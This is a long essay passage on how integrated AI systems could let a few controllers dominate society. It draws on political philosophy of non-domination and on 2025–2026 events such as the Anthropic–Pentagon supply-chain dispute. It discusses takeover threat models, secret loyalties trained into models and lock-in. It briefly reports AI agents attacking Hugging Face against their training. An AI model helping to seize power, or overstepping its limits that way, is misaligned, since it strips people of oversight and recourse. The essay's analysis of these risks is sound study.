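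*Leader Value Added* (2020), by William Easterly and Steven Pennings, estimates how much individual leaders contributed to economic growth, using methods that education researchers developed to measure teachers' contributions to pupils' results. Easterly and Pennings found that growth during a leader's time in office is a very poor guide to that leader's contribution. For most leaders, including many autocrats famous for economic success, they couldn't distinguish the leader's contribution from luck.

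A simplified example shows why. If luck moves a country's growth by about five percentage points from year to year, it can easily move the ten-year average by 1.6 points. If leaders' true contributions to growth typically differ by only one point, luck probably explains most of an unusually good or bad decade. A ruler whose country grew 3.5 points faster than expected would deserve credit for about one of those points.

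Both studies are evidence against the idea that autocrats usually make their people prosperous. But the comparison with AI is loose. Acemoglu and his colleagues think democracy increases growth partly by improving education and investment, and education may no longer matter for growth if AI does the work. The economy could grow enormously under the controllers even if they were neither wise nor kind. Growth figures also don't measure how rulers share the proceeds, which would matter most to people without jobs.

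### Rulers who gave up power

A few autocrats have given up power without losing a war or a revolution. King Jigme Singye Wangchuck of Bhutan had a constitution drafted, abdicated in 2006 in favour of his son and prepared the country for its first parliamentary elections, held in 2008. Many Bhutanese said they would have preferred to keep royal rule. Under the new constitution, parliament and voters can remove a king.

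Bhutan is evidence that a ruler can choose to become replaceable. But the king ruled a small country that depended heavily on India, and he had seen neighbouring monarchies in serious trouble, so he may have wanted to save his own. His kindness also did not extend to everyone in Bhutan. In the early 1990s, about 100,000 Nepali-speaking people fled or were driven out of the country, and most of them spent years in refugee camps.

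Augusto Pinochet of Chile left office much less willingly. His regime's 1980 constitution required a referendum on keeping him in power, and in October 1988 about 56% of voters said no. That night, the head of the air force told reporters that Pinochet had lost, and the commanders of the other services refused to give him emergency powers. He gave up the presidency in 1990 but led the army until 1998. Pinochet kept his regime's promise because the other commanders insisted on it. If one AI system loyal to him had run the air force, the navy and the police, no commander could have refused him emergency powers.

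### Could they promise to hand power back?

Controllers might promise to rule for ten years, until the dangerous period was over, and then hold elections. After ten years, they would have even more power than when they made the promise, and they might sincerely believe that the danger wasn't over.

Someone who cares only about the consequences will keep such a promise if

c + p × L ≥ V

where V is what continued rule is worth to him, c is how bad he would feel about breaking his word, L is what he would lose if others punished him, and p is the chance that they could. If V is 100, c is 10 and L is 200, he keeps his promise only if p is at least 45%. If nobody can punish him, p is zero, and everyone depends on his conscience. Bendahan and colleagues assume in their own model that violating a norm bothers people less as they gain power, so c may shrink along with p.

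OpenAI's history shows how a promise can change as its value grows. The company once limited its early investors' profits to 100 times their investment. According to Drago and Laine, it designed its structure so that if AGI came to make up most of the economy, the world would receive the profits above a certain amount. OpenAI dropped the limit in October 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained some concessions because they could have challenged the change in court, but nobody would have that leverage over controllers who ruled the courts.

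To make their promise credible, the controllers would have to leave other people with some power from the beginning. They could hand over one system at a time, starting with the police, so people could see whether they meant it. They could also adapt Bostrom's suggestion for surveillance and require several independent people to approve any extension of their rule. Suppose five of seven keyholders must agree, and each has a 30% chance of giving in to pressure, whatever the others do. The chance that at least five give in is about 3%, but it could be much closer to 30% if the controllers can choose, bribe or threaten all seven together.

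The AI should also stop obeying the controllers on a fixed date unless the keyholders vote to renew the arrangement. Otherwise, the controllers could stay in power just by preventing a vote to remove them.

AI might make such promises easier to keep. Developers could train the army's AI to obey an elected parliament from the promised date, whatever the controllers later said. Outsiders would have to check that the AI had no secret loyalty, and no one could have the power to retrain it alone. The promise would be convincing because controllers who allowed all this would immediately give up much of their power.

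### After the first controllers

Even if the first controllers were kind, their successors might not be. For most of the second century, Rome was ruled by a series of capable emperors who had no surviving sons and adopted their successors. Marcus Aurelius then left the empire to his son Commodus, who was a disastrous ruler. If each succession has an 80% chance of producing a good ruler, the chance of five good rulers in a row is about 33%.

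Succession has also freed people from bad regimes, because a dictator can't know what his heir will do. Francisco Franco, the dictator of Spain, chose Juan Carlos as his heir and boasted that he had left everything "tied up, and well tied up". After Franco died in 1975, Juan Carlos became king and helped to dismantle the dictatorship, and Spain held free elections in 1977.

AI could cause lock-in, a state of affairs that becomes practically impossible to reverse. 80,000 Hours warns that a government run by AI could preserve a dictator's values long after his death. If Spain's army and police had consisted of AI loyal to Franco's wishes, the king might have been unable to hold elections even if he wanted them. Bostrom thinks a singleton with good enough surveillance and control of people's minds might last forever.

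Kind controllers might be tempted to use lock-in to protect people from a future Commodus. They could tell the AI to feed and house everyone forever and forbid any successor to change the rules. That would remove the 1% risk each year, provided the AI understood the rules and kept obeying them, but it would also preserve the controllers' mistakes. Marcus Aurelius tried to be a good man, but he lived in a society that depended on slaves, and if he had made its laws permanent, slavery would still be legal.

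## If they treated everyone well, would it still be domination?

Suppose the controllers and all their successors turn out to be kind and competent. The retired bus driver gets her pension on time and sees a better doctor than she ever had. Nobody has ever blocked her card, although the controllers could do it in a second. Whether she has anything to complain about depends on what freedom is.

### The slave with a kind master

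On the most familiar view, freedom is the absence of interference. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin wrote that people are unfree to the degree that others prevent them from doing what they could otherwise do. By that measure, the bus driver is as free as anyone.

Philip Pettit asks us to consider a slave whose master is kind. The slave picks his own work and friends, and nobody has ever hit him. But he makes these choices by his master's permission, and if she changes her mind, he has to stop. By Berlin's measure he is free, which seems wrong. Pettit is the philosopher who has done most to revive an older view of freedom. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026), a recent draft, traces that view to ancient Rome, where a free person could make the ordinary choices of life whatever anyone else wanted, and a slave couldn't, however much latitude his master gave him.

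Freedom in this sense is non-domination. Someone dominates you in a choice if he can interfere in it more or less at will, even if he never does. He could interfere by removing an option, penalizing it, deceiving you about it or threatening to do any of these. In Pettit's example, an employer could fire a worker for her political opinions but lets her say what she likes at election time, so she speaks freely only because he doesn't mind.

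Pettit wants people to be protected in their basic liberties, the choices they need for a good life in their society, such as speaking, moving house, changing jobs and owning things. They have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, which he calls the eyeball test. This doesn't require that nobody has any power over anyone. You can pass the test with a much richer neighbour if the law, or the prospect of everyone else's contempt, stops him from using his money against you. The bus driver can't pass it with someone who could close her account and cancel her operation, however nice he is.

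Pettit thinks the controllers would dominate her even if she felt no fear and didn't know they existed. He thinks that if she found out years later, she would see that she had been in a bad position all along. But the person with the power must know he has it, because otherwise he can't use it at will. Executives whose software happened to connect every bank and clinic would therefore dominate nobody until they learned what it could do. This is an odd result, though they would probably find out before long.

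### From friendly machines to friendly people

In 1970, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if computers took control we would survive at their sufferance, and that with luck they might keep us as pets. Many people who worry about this try to work out how to make such a machine friendly. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that friendliness wouldn't make us free. His argument goes roughly like this:

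1. People are free only if nobody can interfere in their choices arbitrarily, that is, without having to respect their interests as they themselves see them.
2. A powerful ruler has to respect those interests only if people can challenge what he does and stop him if his answer doesn't convince them. Against a government, their last resort is to overthrow it.
3. A superintelligent machine could defeat any human attempt to limit its power.
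4. Its own wishes would therefore be the only thing that kept it from harming us.
5. So it would dominate us, even if it never did us any harm.

The third step is an assumption, but Sparrow's opponents share it. They focus on making the machine friendly because they doubt anyone could restrain an unfriendly one.

Sparrow agrees that a friendly machine could be a useful tool if it asked us what we wanted and then did it, but if it ever stopped listening, we couldn't make it start again. A guarantee that it would never want to hurt us wouldn't satisfy him either, because it still could if it wanted to. For us to be free, its design would have to make it impossible for it ever to want to hurt us. He doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence, and he points out that a machine with fixed motives would also keep any mistaken idea it had of what was good for us.

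The argument becomes simpler in one respect when the masters are people who direct the machine, because nobody doubts that people have wills of their own. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025), which applies Pettit's idea to social media companies, discusses a claim by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms can't dominate anyone because they have no will. Sparks and Jayaram even think that rule by algorithm could reduce domination, because it leaves less to the moods and prejudices of officials. But they add the condition that if a bank lets an algorithm decide who gets a loan, citizens need equal influence over the bank's officials. Otherwise, the algorithm may just pass on the will of the people who made it. An integrated AI system that follows a few controllers fails this condition by definition.

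The third step also loses much of its support. Sparrow's machine is beyond our control because it is so much cleverer than we are. The controllers are ordinary people who are powerful because the system follows their orders rather than someone else's. A court with authority over the system could overrule them, and voters could replace them in an election. If they dominate everyone, they do so through an arrangement that people could have made differently, so the bus driver has a stronger complaint than a pet would.

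It is also easier to see how human masters who "would not" harm people might become masters who "could not". If the controllers' AI refused to cut off a critic's medicine, and they could not retrain it, they could not harm her that way even if they came to hate her. But if nobody else could correct the AI either, Sparrow's original argument would apply again, with the machine as master.

### Does a power that nobody uses matter?

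Freedom may matter mainly for its benefits. Most defenders of non-domination value it because it is good for people's well-being, according to Lovett and Pettit's *Preserving Republican Freedom* (2019). If the controllers could cure cancer, a woman with a tumour might reasonably prefer living under a kind master to dying a free citizen. 80,000 Hours points out that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. For many of them, the choice would be between two masters, and the kind one would be better.

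This reply shows that domination can be worth accepting, and Sparrow concedes that we might sometimes have to agree to be AI's pets. But it doesn't show that a kind master's power stops being domination. The woman with the tumour needs the cure, not the controllers' power over her bank account, so the bargain makes sense only if she can't get the cure without accepting that power. There are also some benefits of freedom that no master can give. Sparrow mentions being spared the effort of keeping a superior happy and the difficulty of making plans when you don't know how he will react.

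*The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) summarises an objection from Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who argue that the probability of interference is what counts. In their view, if we care about how much interference people can expect over time, we already capture everything valuable in Pettit's idea. Suppose that officials in a democracy wrongly freeze one account in 100 each year, while kind controllers have a one in 1,000 chance each year of turning nasty and freezing them all. The bus driver is then ten times as likely to lose her account in the democracy. Carter and Kramer could add that a wrongly frozen account is easier to recover in a democracy, so these figures alone don't settle where she is freer. But they would still decide by estimating what is likely to happen to her, so they would judge her freer under the controllers if the controllers were kind enough.

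Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could crush everyone nearby but spends his days foraging and meditating. Kramer says the giant dominates his neighbours but doesn't make them any less free. Many people will agree, but the giant can leave his neighbours alone because he has no part in their lives. The controllers can't leave people alone, because their system has to decide who waits longest for treatment. They therefore use their power over people every day, even if they use it fairly.

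Pettit answers that you have more reason for concern when someone is more likely to harm you, but that being in his power is a separate reason. Readers who don't already share Pettit's view may think this only restates it.

Ingham and Lovett (2019) give a better answer in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, which looks at how unused power changes people's behaviour. In their model, a person with power over you steps in if he wants to stop you more than he wants to avoid the trouble it would bring him. Your flatmate could lock you in your room, but he would go to prison, so only a deranged flatmate would do it. A slave owner who wants to stop a slave only has to get out of his chair, cross a hot lawn and speak to his foreman. Ingham and Lovett then ask what would change if everyone knew that the person with power would never use it, and everyone knew that everyone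 else knew. You would treat your flatmate exactly as before, so you can ignore his power. The slave would stop flattering his owner, which shows that he can't ignore the owner's power now, even if it is never used.

They apply the same test to a wife whose husband has the legal right to stop her from taking a job. She may be certain that he never would. But employers don't know this, so they don't recruit her, and because she expects that, she has less reason to learn a trade. The husband's power deprives her of a career even though the probability that he will use it is zero.

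Kind controllers would have the same effect. Giving the system an instruction would take them less effort than the owner's walk across the lawn. A landlord who wasn't sure how the controllers felt about a journalist might let his flat to someone else, and an editor might drop her column. Carter and Kramer can count these losses too, since landlords and editors also close off options. But they then have to consider more than how likely the controllers are to interfere, so the controllers' kindness is no longer enough to show that people keep their options. To remove the losses, everyone would have to know that the controllers would never punish anyone, and know that everyone else knew it, which is very hard to achieve while the controllers are still able to punish people.

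### Could any crowd dominate us?

Simpson raises a more radical objection, using the case of a slave with three kind masters. No master could overpower the slave alone, but any two could together. Simpson argues that the masters dominate him despite their kindness, because he depends on their joint goodwill just as he would depend on the goodwill of one strong master.

All of us are in a similar position. Simpson describes a Dalit, a member of the group once known as "untouchables", who draws water from a well that higher castes also use. Within living memory, villagers might have killed him for it. Now they have all come to reject caste, and he doesn't worry about them. But they could still attack him together, and only their convictions prevent it. If a slave with a good master is still unfree, then so is the Dalit. The police can't free him either, because in Pettit's theory the people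 ultimately control the police, and they could join forces against any one of their number. *Republican freedom, rights, and the coalition problem* (Dowding 2011) had already raised a related difficulty.

Simpson concludes that non-domination is impossible and that everyone's freedom depends partly on other people's virtue. This would weaken the objection to kind controllers, because depending on their consciences would not be a new kind of misfortune if we have always depended on our neighbours'.

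Ingham and Lovett reply that a group has power over you only if its members would act together to stop you if each of them wanted to enough, and often they wouldn't. Suppose two strangers could keep you out of a town, but only by acting together. Each values success at 10 and loses 1 by taking part, so each gains 9 if both take part, but anyone who acts alone loses 1 and achieves nothing. If each expects the other to stay at home, both will stay at home, although both would gain by acting together. Larger groups find it harder to act together, because people don't know what the others want and each hopes that someone else will do the work.

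In the village, everyone believes that everyone has rejected caste. A villager who secretly changed his mind would expect no help, so he would do nothing, even if all the others had secretly changed their minds too. The villagers are what Ingham and Lovett call a mere multitude, which can't dominate anyone. If most people in the area still enforced caste and would back one another up, they would be a team, and the Dalit would be unfree even on a day when everyone at the well happened to be tolerant. In Pettit's terms, the villagers might one day become a group with power over the Dalit, but they are not one now.

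This is a good answer to Simpson, but it doesn't exempt the controllers from the charge of domination. Suppose five people direct the system and meet every Monday. Each knows what the others think, one instruction is enough, and acting takes so little work that there is hardly anything to leave to someone else. Because the five can act as a team, Ingham and Lovett's answer explains why they dominate the bus driver and five million strangers don't.

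The answer relies on the fact that hurting someone illegally usually takes many people, who have trouble organising. It becomes less comforting as fewer people are needed. If four engineers who eat lunch together could take over the system, they would be a team too, even if they had never thought of doing it, and Simpson would be closer to the truth than he is today. Citizens also have to be a potential team, ready to act if officials abuse their power. Ingham and Lovett think this takes the right institutions and enough confidence that others will join in. A system that read everyone's messages could identify the organisers of a protest before they had made contact with each other.

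The controllers might divide control among several keyholders to make their promises believable, but this would only partly solve the problem. Simpson mentions a nuclear launch that needs three officials to turn their keys at the same moment. Together, the three can still start a war. Likewise, seven keyholders who are old friends would still dominate everyone else. It would be much safer to choose keyholders who distrust one another and whom outsiders can dismiss.

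### Consent and the right to leave

People might agree to the arrangement. Pettit allows that someone can interfere with you without dominating you if you set the terms. In one of his examples, Andrea gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only at 24 hours' notice. If she asks for it at midnight and he refuses, he is following her instructions, and she can still have it the next day. But if she had told him to keep the key forever and decide for himself when she might drink, he would dominate her even though she had agreed to it.

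A nation that voted to hand power to kind controllers would be like Andrea only if it could later vote to take the power back. The vote also wouldn't bind foreigners, and it is hard to see how it could bind children born afterwards. People may also agree because they are desperate. Pettit wants welfare laws partly so that nobody can use another person's need to get her to sign a contract that leaves her in his power. If the controllers own the only cure for a disease, a patient may accept their rule because she wants to live, so her signature is very little evidence that their rule is legitimate.

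A right to leave is worth more, since people can use it repeatedly. Ingham and Lovett consider an employer who wants to tell a worker how to dress. If other firms would pay her just as well, she can quit, and because he knows this, he doesn't try. She has no such protection in a company town, where one firm runs everything. Her protection depends on having somewhere to go that the same people don't control, not on the employer's character or the wording of her contract, which may let her leave in both places. Even kind controllers of the whole world couldn't offer such an exit, though kind controllers of a single country could.

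### A valley that says no

Perhaps the controllers could let people opt out and stay where they are. Suppose a valley of 5,000 people wants nothing to do with the system. The controllers guarantee the valley its land, medicine and safety, and they keep their word for 30 years. The valley elects its own council and runs its own school. It is hard to think of a better outcome for people who refuse the system.

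But the guarantee depends on things the controllers hold. The valley's title to its land is an entry in a registry the system maintains. If a mining company moved the boundary stones, the controllers' police would have to move them back. Perhaps 25 people in the valley need insulin from outside, which keeps for only two or three years, even in a refrigerator. The controllers also promise safety, but nobody else is strong enough to be much of a threat, so they are mostly promising not to harm the valley themselves.

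The effects would show in small decisions. A teacher plans a lesson on how the controllers came to power, and the council asks her to wait until the insulin contract is renewed. Nobody outside the valley asked for the delay, and the controllers might be embarrassed to hear of it. She would teach the lesson if everyone knew that the insulin would always come.

A written treaty wouldn't be enough. In 1867, the Kiowa and Comanche signed one with the United States that reserved land for them and required three-quarters of their adult men to sign before any of it could be given up. Congress later opened the land to settlers, and the Kiowa leader Lone Wolf sued, arguing that too few men had signed and that officials had obtained the signatures by fraud. In 1903, the Supreme Court, part of the same government that had signed the treaty, ruled that Congress could break it and that judges had to presume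 Congress had acted in good faith.

The valley could become much more secure even if the controllers' intentions stayed the same. A two-year stock of insulin would give it time to look for help, and a second manufacturer that the controllers didn't direct would be better still. A court could protect its land if the police obeyed the court even when it ruled against the controllers. An ally with its own army could inflict serious losses on an attacker. But a court that can overrule the controllers contradicts the argument's fourth premise, and independent suppliers and allies weaken the fifth. The guarantee is reliable only to the extent that the controllers have less power than they have in the argument.

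### How to tell authority from domination

The problem for people in the valley is that they can't do anything if the controllers change their minds. Dependence alone can't be the problem, because people under ordinary governments also depend on others for land, medicine and safety. The valley's lack of recourse suggests some practical questions to ask anyone who runs an integrated AI system.

Everything else depends on whether people can find out what the system does. A patient can't object to losing her place on a waiting list if she doesn't know it happened. Inspectors aren't much use if the controllers choose them and decide what they see. Critics should be able to pick some of the inspectors, who would need to rerun individual decisions and check that nobody had secretly retrained the model.

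Pettit's idea of non-arbitrary power requires that the people affected can challenge it effectively, so one test is whether they can contest a decision and win. A complaints office may correct thousands of billing errors and still never rule against the controllers on anything they care about. A better sign is that the controllers have lost a case that mattered to them and obeyed the court.

If people can't remove the controllers, the controllers may soon dismiss judges who rule against them. An election isn't enough if the AI keeps obeying the losers, so the test is whether it would immediately take orders from their successors instead.

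One test is whether even someone with debts, no relatives abroad and a daily need for insulin could leave without ruin. Ordinary states do badly on this test, because almost everyone who leaves one state has to live in another. A government can still be legitimate if its people can inspect, contest and replace it. If they can't, a real chance to leave may be their only protection, and people in the valley don't have one.

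Philosophers who reject Pettit's theory could accept much of this list. Niko Kolodny, whom Pettit's draft criticises at length, thinks that the real evil is ranking as another person's inferior and that exposure to someone's power matters less. Pettit objects that, on Kolodny's view, a husband with legal power over his wife would solve her problem just by being entirely well-meaning and regretting that power. Yet Kolodny also finds unequal power less objectionable when people can easily escape it, when officials answer to citizens and when everyone has an equal opportunity to influence those officials.

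Passing these tests would reduce domination without ending it. Somebody has to decide whether gambling is legal, and Ingham and Lovett admit that popular control only moves such decisions to the majority. A majority could treat the valley as badly as five controllers could. The power to vote rulers out mainly protects people who can win elections, so a small minority has to rely more on courts, inspection and the ability to leave.

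The same arrangement can also be domination for some people and not for others. American voters can help remove the officials who sanctioned judges of the International Criminal Court, but the judges can't. If American voters controlled an integrated AI system that the whole world depended on, and used it generously, Americans might be citizens of a legitimate democracy while everyone else was still dominated.

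## What limits narrow control today, and do the limits hold?

Nobody today commands AI in the way the controllers in the argument would. Company executives and heads of government come closest, but a board can still dismiss a chief executive, and a judge can still overrule a minister. These powers protect everyone else only if the executive or minister can't take them away, and several of these powers faced serious tests in 2026.

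### Employees and directors

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with the directors. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats. The board had the legal power to remove him, but the company couldn't do without its employees, who used that leverage to protect him. Powerful employees therefore won't always make a company's leadership more accountable.

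Google's employees used the same leverage against their managers in 2018. About 4,000 of them signed a petition against Project Maven, a military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons. But the Pentagon continued the programme with other companies, and Google dropped the promise in February 2025.

Employees lose this leverage once AI can do their jobs. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an AI company replaces its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions too, but the managers argue successfully that this would harm productivity. Building a secret loyalty into the next model may not be illegal, so the system would do it if the chief executive asked.

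Directors are harder to automate, but they depend on whoever appoints them. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that AI companies need more separation of power than other firms, and gives Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as an example. The company set up this independent body to hold it to its mission and gave it the right to choose a majority of the directors. But under the arrangement Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. No public dispute has yet shown whether the trustees would overrule Amodei.

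### The rules companies give their models

Companies also write rules for the AI itself. Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution. The January 2026 version forbids Claude from helping any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate military, economic or social control, even if Anthropic asks. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such seizures have historically needed. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider how someone is gaining it, whether courts and elections can still check it, and whether the person is acting openly.

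OpenAI's Model Spec, the rulebook for its models, addresses the subject less directly. The December 2025 version rules out using the models for mass surveillance, for large-scale manipulation, or to erode civic participation. OpenAI's 2018 charter also commits the company to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power".

The companies can rewrite these documents whenever they like. Anthropic's constitution covers the models it offers to the general public, and the company has said that some specialised models don't fully fit it. Training doesn't guarantee obedience either, as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents showed.

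There is little public evidence of how a model would respond if its own developer wanted help with a coup, but a 2025 incident shows how a developer handled ordinary refusals. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic then worked with the government to let the agency use the model for its public health mission. Training can therefore make a model refuse even a government, but the developer can remove the refusal when it has a reason to, which in this case was a good one.

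### What governments can require of companies

Governments can already investigate AI companies under ordinary law. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has opened an investigation into several. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) expects it to make executives testify and hand over documents. But the FTC is a better check on executives than on the president. President Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and its chairman is now also a vice chair of Trump's AI task force.

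Amodei wants the United States to regulate advanced AI much as it regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that failed. A president could abuse that power, for example by delaying a critic's product, so Amodei would limit that power to these four dangers and add protections against political favouritism.

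None of the four tests measures whether a few people could use the model to take power, and a model could pass all four and still do whatever its owner wanted. The test for automated research comes closest, because an executive might use such research to build secret loyalties into AI models without involving any employees.

The Trump administration has chosen a lighter approach. On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a single page of voluntary commitments. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangers such as hacking or helping with biological or chemical weapons. An internal team and then an outside auditor would check the monitoring, and an independent board committee would make sure the company fixed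 any problems.

At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim to have the board committees meet by then. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

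The accord does little to constrain the people in charge. Each company hires its own auditor, who reports to the company's board. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he might soon remove a committee that wanted to overrule him. The monitoring looks for models that enter computer systems in unintended ways, so it wouldn't cover access that a chief executive had secretly ordered, though an auditor might still discover the scheme. The accord also places no limits on how the government may use AI.

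Outside evaluators who work inside a company should see more than an occasional auditor does. In September 2026, Amodei promised to bring such evaluators into Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. But a chief executive can usually withdraw a voluntary promise, just as OpenAI dropped its limit on investors' profits. The evaluators would restrain him only if he couldn't dismiss them and they could publish a warning without his permission.

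A legal duty is harder to escape. A company can't cancel an audit required by Illinois' SB 315, one of several state AI safety laws that Anthropic supported, just because its chief executive dislikes the findings. But an auditor can only report a problem, and somebody else has to act on it. A state also has no authority to inspect how the federal government uses AI, so state audits don't cover its use by the president or the army.

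### What Anthropic and the Pentagon wanted

The most revealing test of these limits so far was a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The facts come mostly from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, the Pentagon's terms allowed it to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal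 autonomous warfare, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing surveillance law hadn't anticipated what AI could do.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable, but that many other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it didn't, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally uses for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to force Anthropic to comply. The threats contradicted each other because they treated Claude as both too dangerous to buy and essential.

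Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military business. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon that night.

The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that was true, the Pentagon and its supplier were arguing about whether a supplier could rule out uses the Pentagon had no plans for.

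### What the courts did

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company went to two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She pointed out that the Pentagon had kept negotiating a contract with the company immediately after calling it a danger. Her order permanently blocks the broader ban.

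The federal appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the government. In April, it refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued, partly on the grounds that judges shouldn't manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active military conflict. On 25 September, it upheld that designation by two votes to one.

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority didn't think a supplier needed bad intentions to be a risk. The dissenting judge thought the law required malice. The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people would die as a result. The Pentagon had also skipped a legally required procedure before the designation, but the majority considered this harmless, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit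 Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of defence contracts, while Lin's order protects Anthropic's other business. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court still hadn't decided on 20 November, when the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

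Without the courts' protection, any company that wanted defence contracts would have had to drop Anthropic altogether. Anthropic still lost its military business in the meantime, but it could afford to. It says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars, yet in November it raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, more than any company before it, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A small firm that depended on defence contracts might have given in within a week.

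The April decision is more worrying for the wider argument. Judges are most reluctant to interfere with the armed forces during a war or an emergency, and a leader who wanted to seize power would probably claim there was one.

The reasoning in the September ruling could also apply far beyond Anthropic. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings people can't inspect. At the hearing in Washington, Judge Neomi Rao called such AI a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If unpredictability is enough to make a supplier a risk, the Pentagon could exclude almost any AI company, and could single out those that argue with it. Anthropic made a similar point when it asked for a rehearing, warning that companies now risk punishment for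 refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

### Did the refusal check the state or rule it?

People who sided with the government saw the refusal as a private company trying to control the army. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that authority over the military belonged to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reports. Thayer (2026), speaking for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, makes the argument more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks an army faces too much uncertainty if a supplier it depends on reserves control over lawful uses of its technology.

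This is a serious objection, because Americans can vote out a president but had no say in choosing Amodei. If one company could decide which lawful operations an army carried out, its executives would already have some of the power that, according to the argument, the controllers would have.

Supporters of Anthropic saw a private company refusing to help the state do something dangerous. Employees of OpenAI and Google, its two main competitors, filed a brief supporting it. So did 17 former national security officials who had served under presidents of both parties. The officials argued that no company could keep a promise to develop AI safely if every safeguard the Pentagon disliked led to such a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

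The details of the case suggest that Anthropic had much less power over the army than its critics feared. It couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude, and it had no technical means of enforcing the two restrictions in its contract. Unlike Musk, who could decide during a war whether Ukrainian drones had a connection near Crimea, Anthropic could only decline to sell, and the Pentagon could buy from someone else. Anthropic did have some influence through training, since a model may refuse a task even if the contract allows it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the appeals court relied on this influence and on the possibility of future updates.

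Because the Pentagon had other suppliers, Anthropic's refusal posed little threat to elected government, but it also gave citizens little protection. If one company won't help a government watch its people, the government can ask another. The refusal would protect Americans much better if every leading company joined in, but then a handful of executives could veto an elected government's decisions, including ones that most voters supported. Congress could avoid this dilemma by making the two restrictions law. The law would bind the Pentagon and every supplier, and voters could elect people to change it.

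### Courts and Congress over the government

Judges and legislators can restrain a government only if they know what it is doing. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth set up Project Meridian to advise the Pentagon on future military technology. Its leaders include Musk and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril. Three watchdog groups sued because they believed the project was breaking a law that requires many advisory committees to meet in public and open their records.

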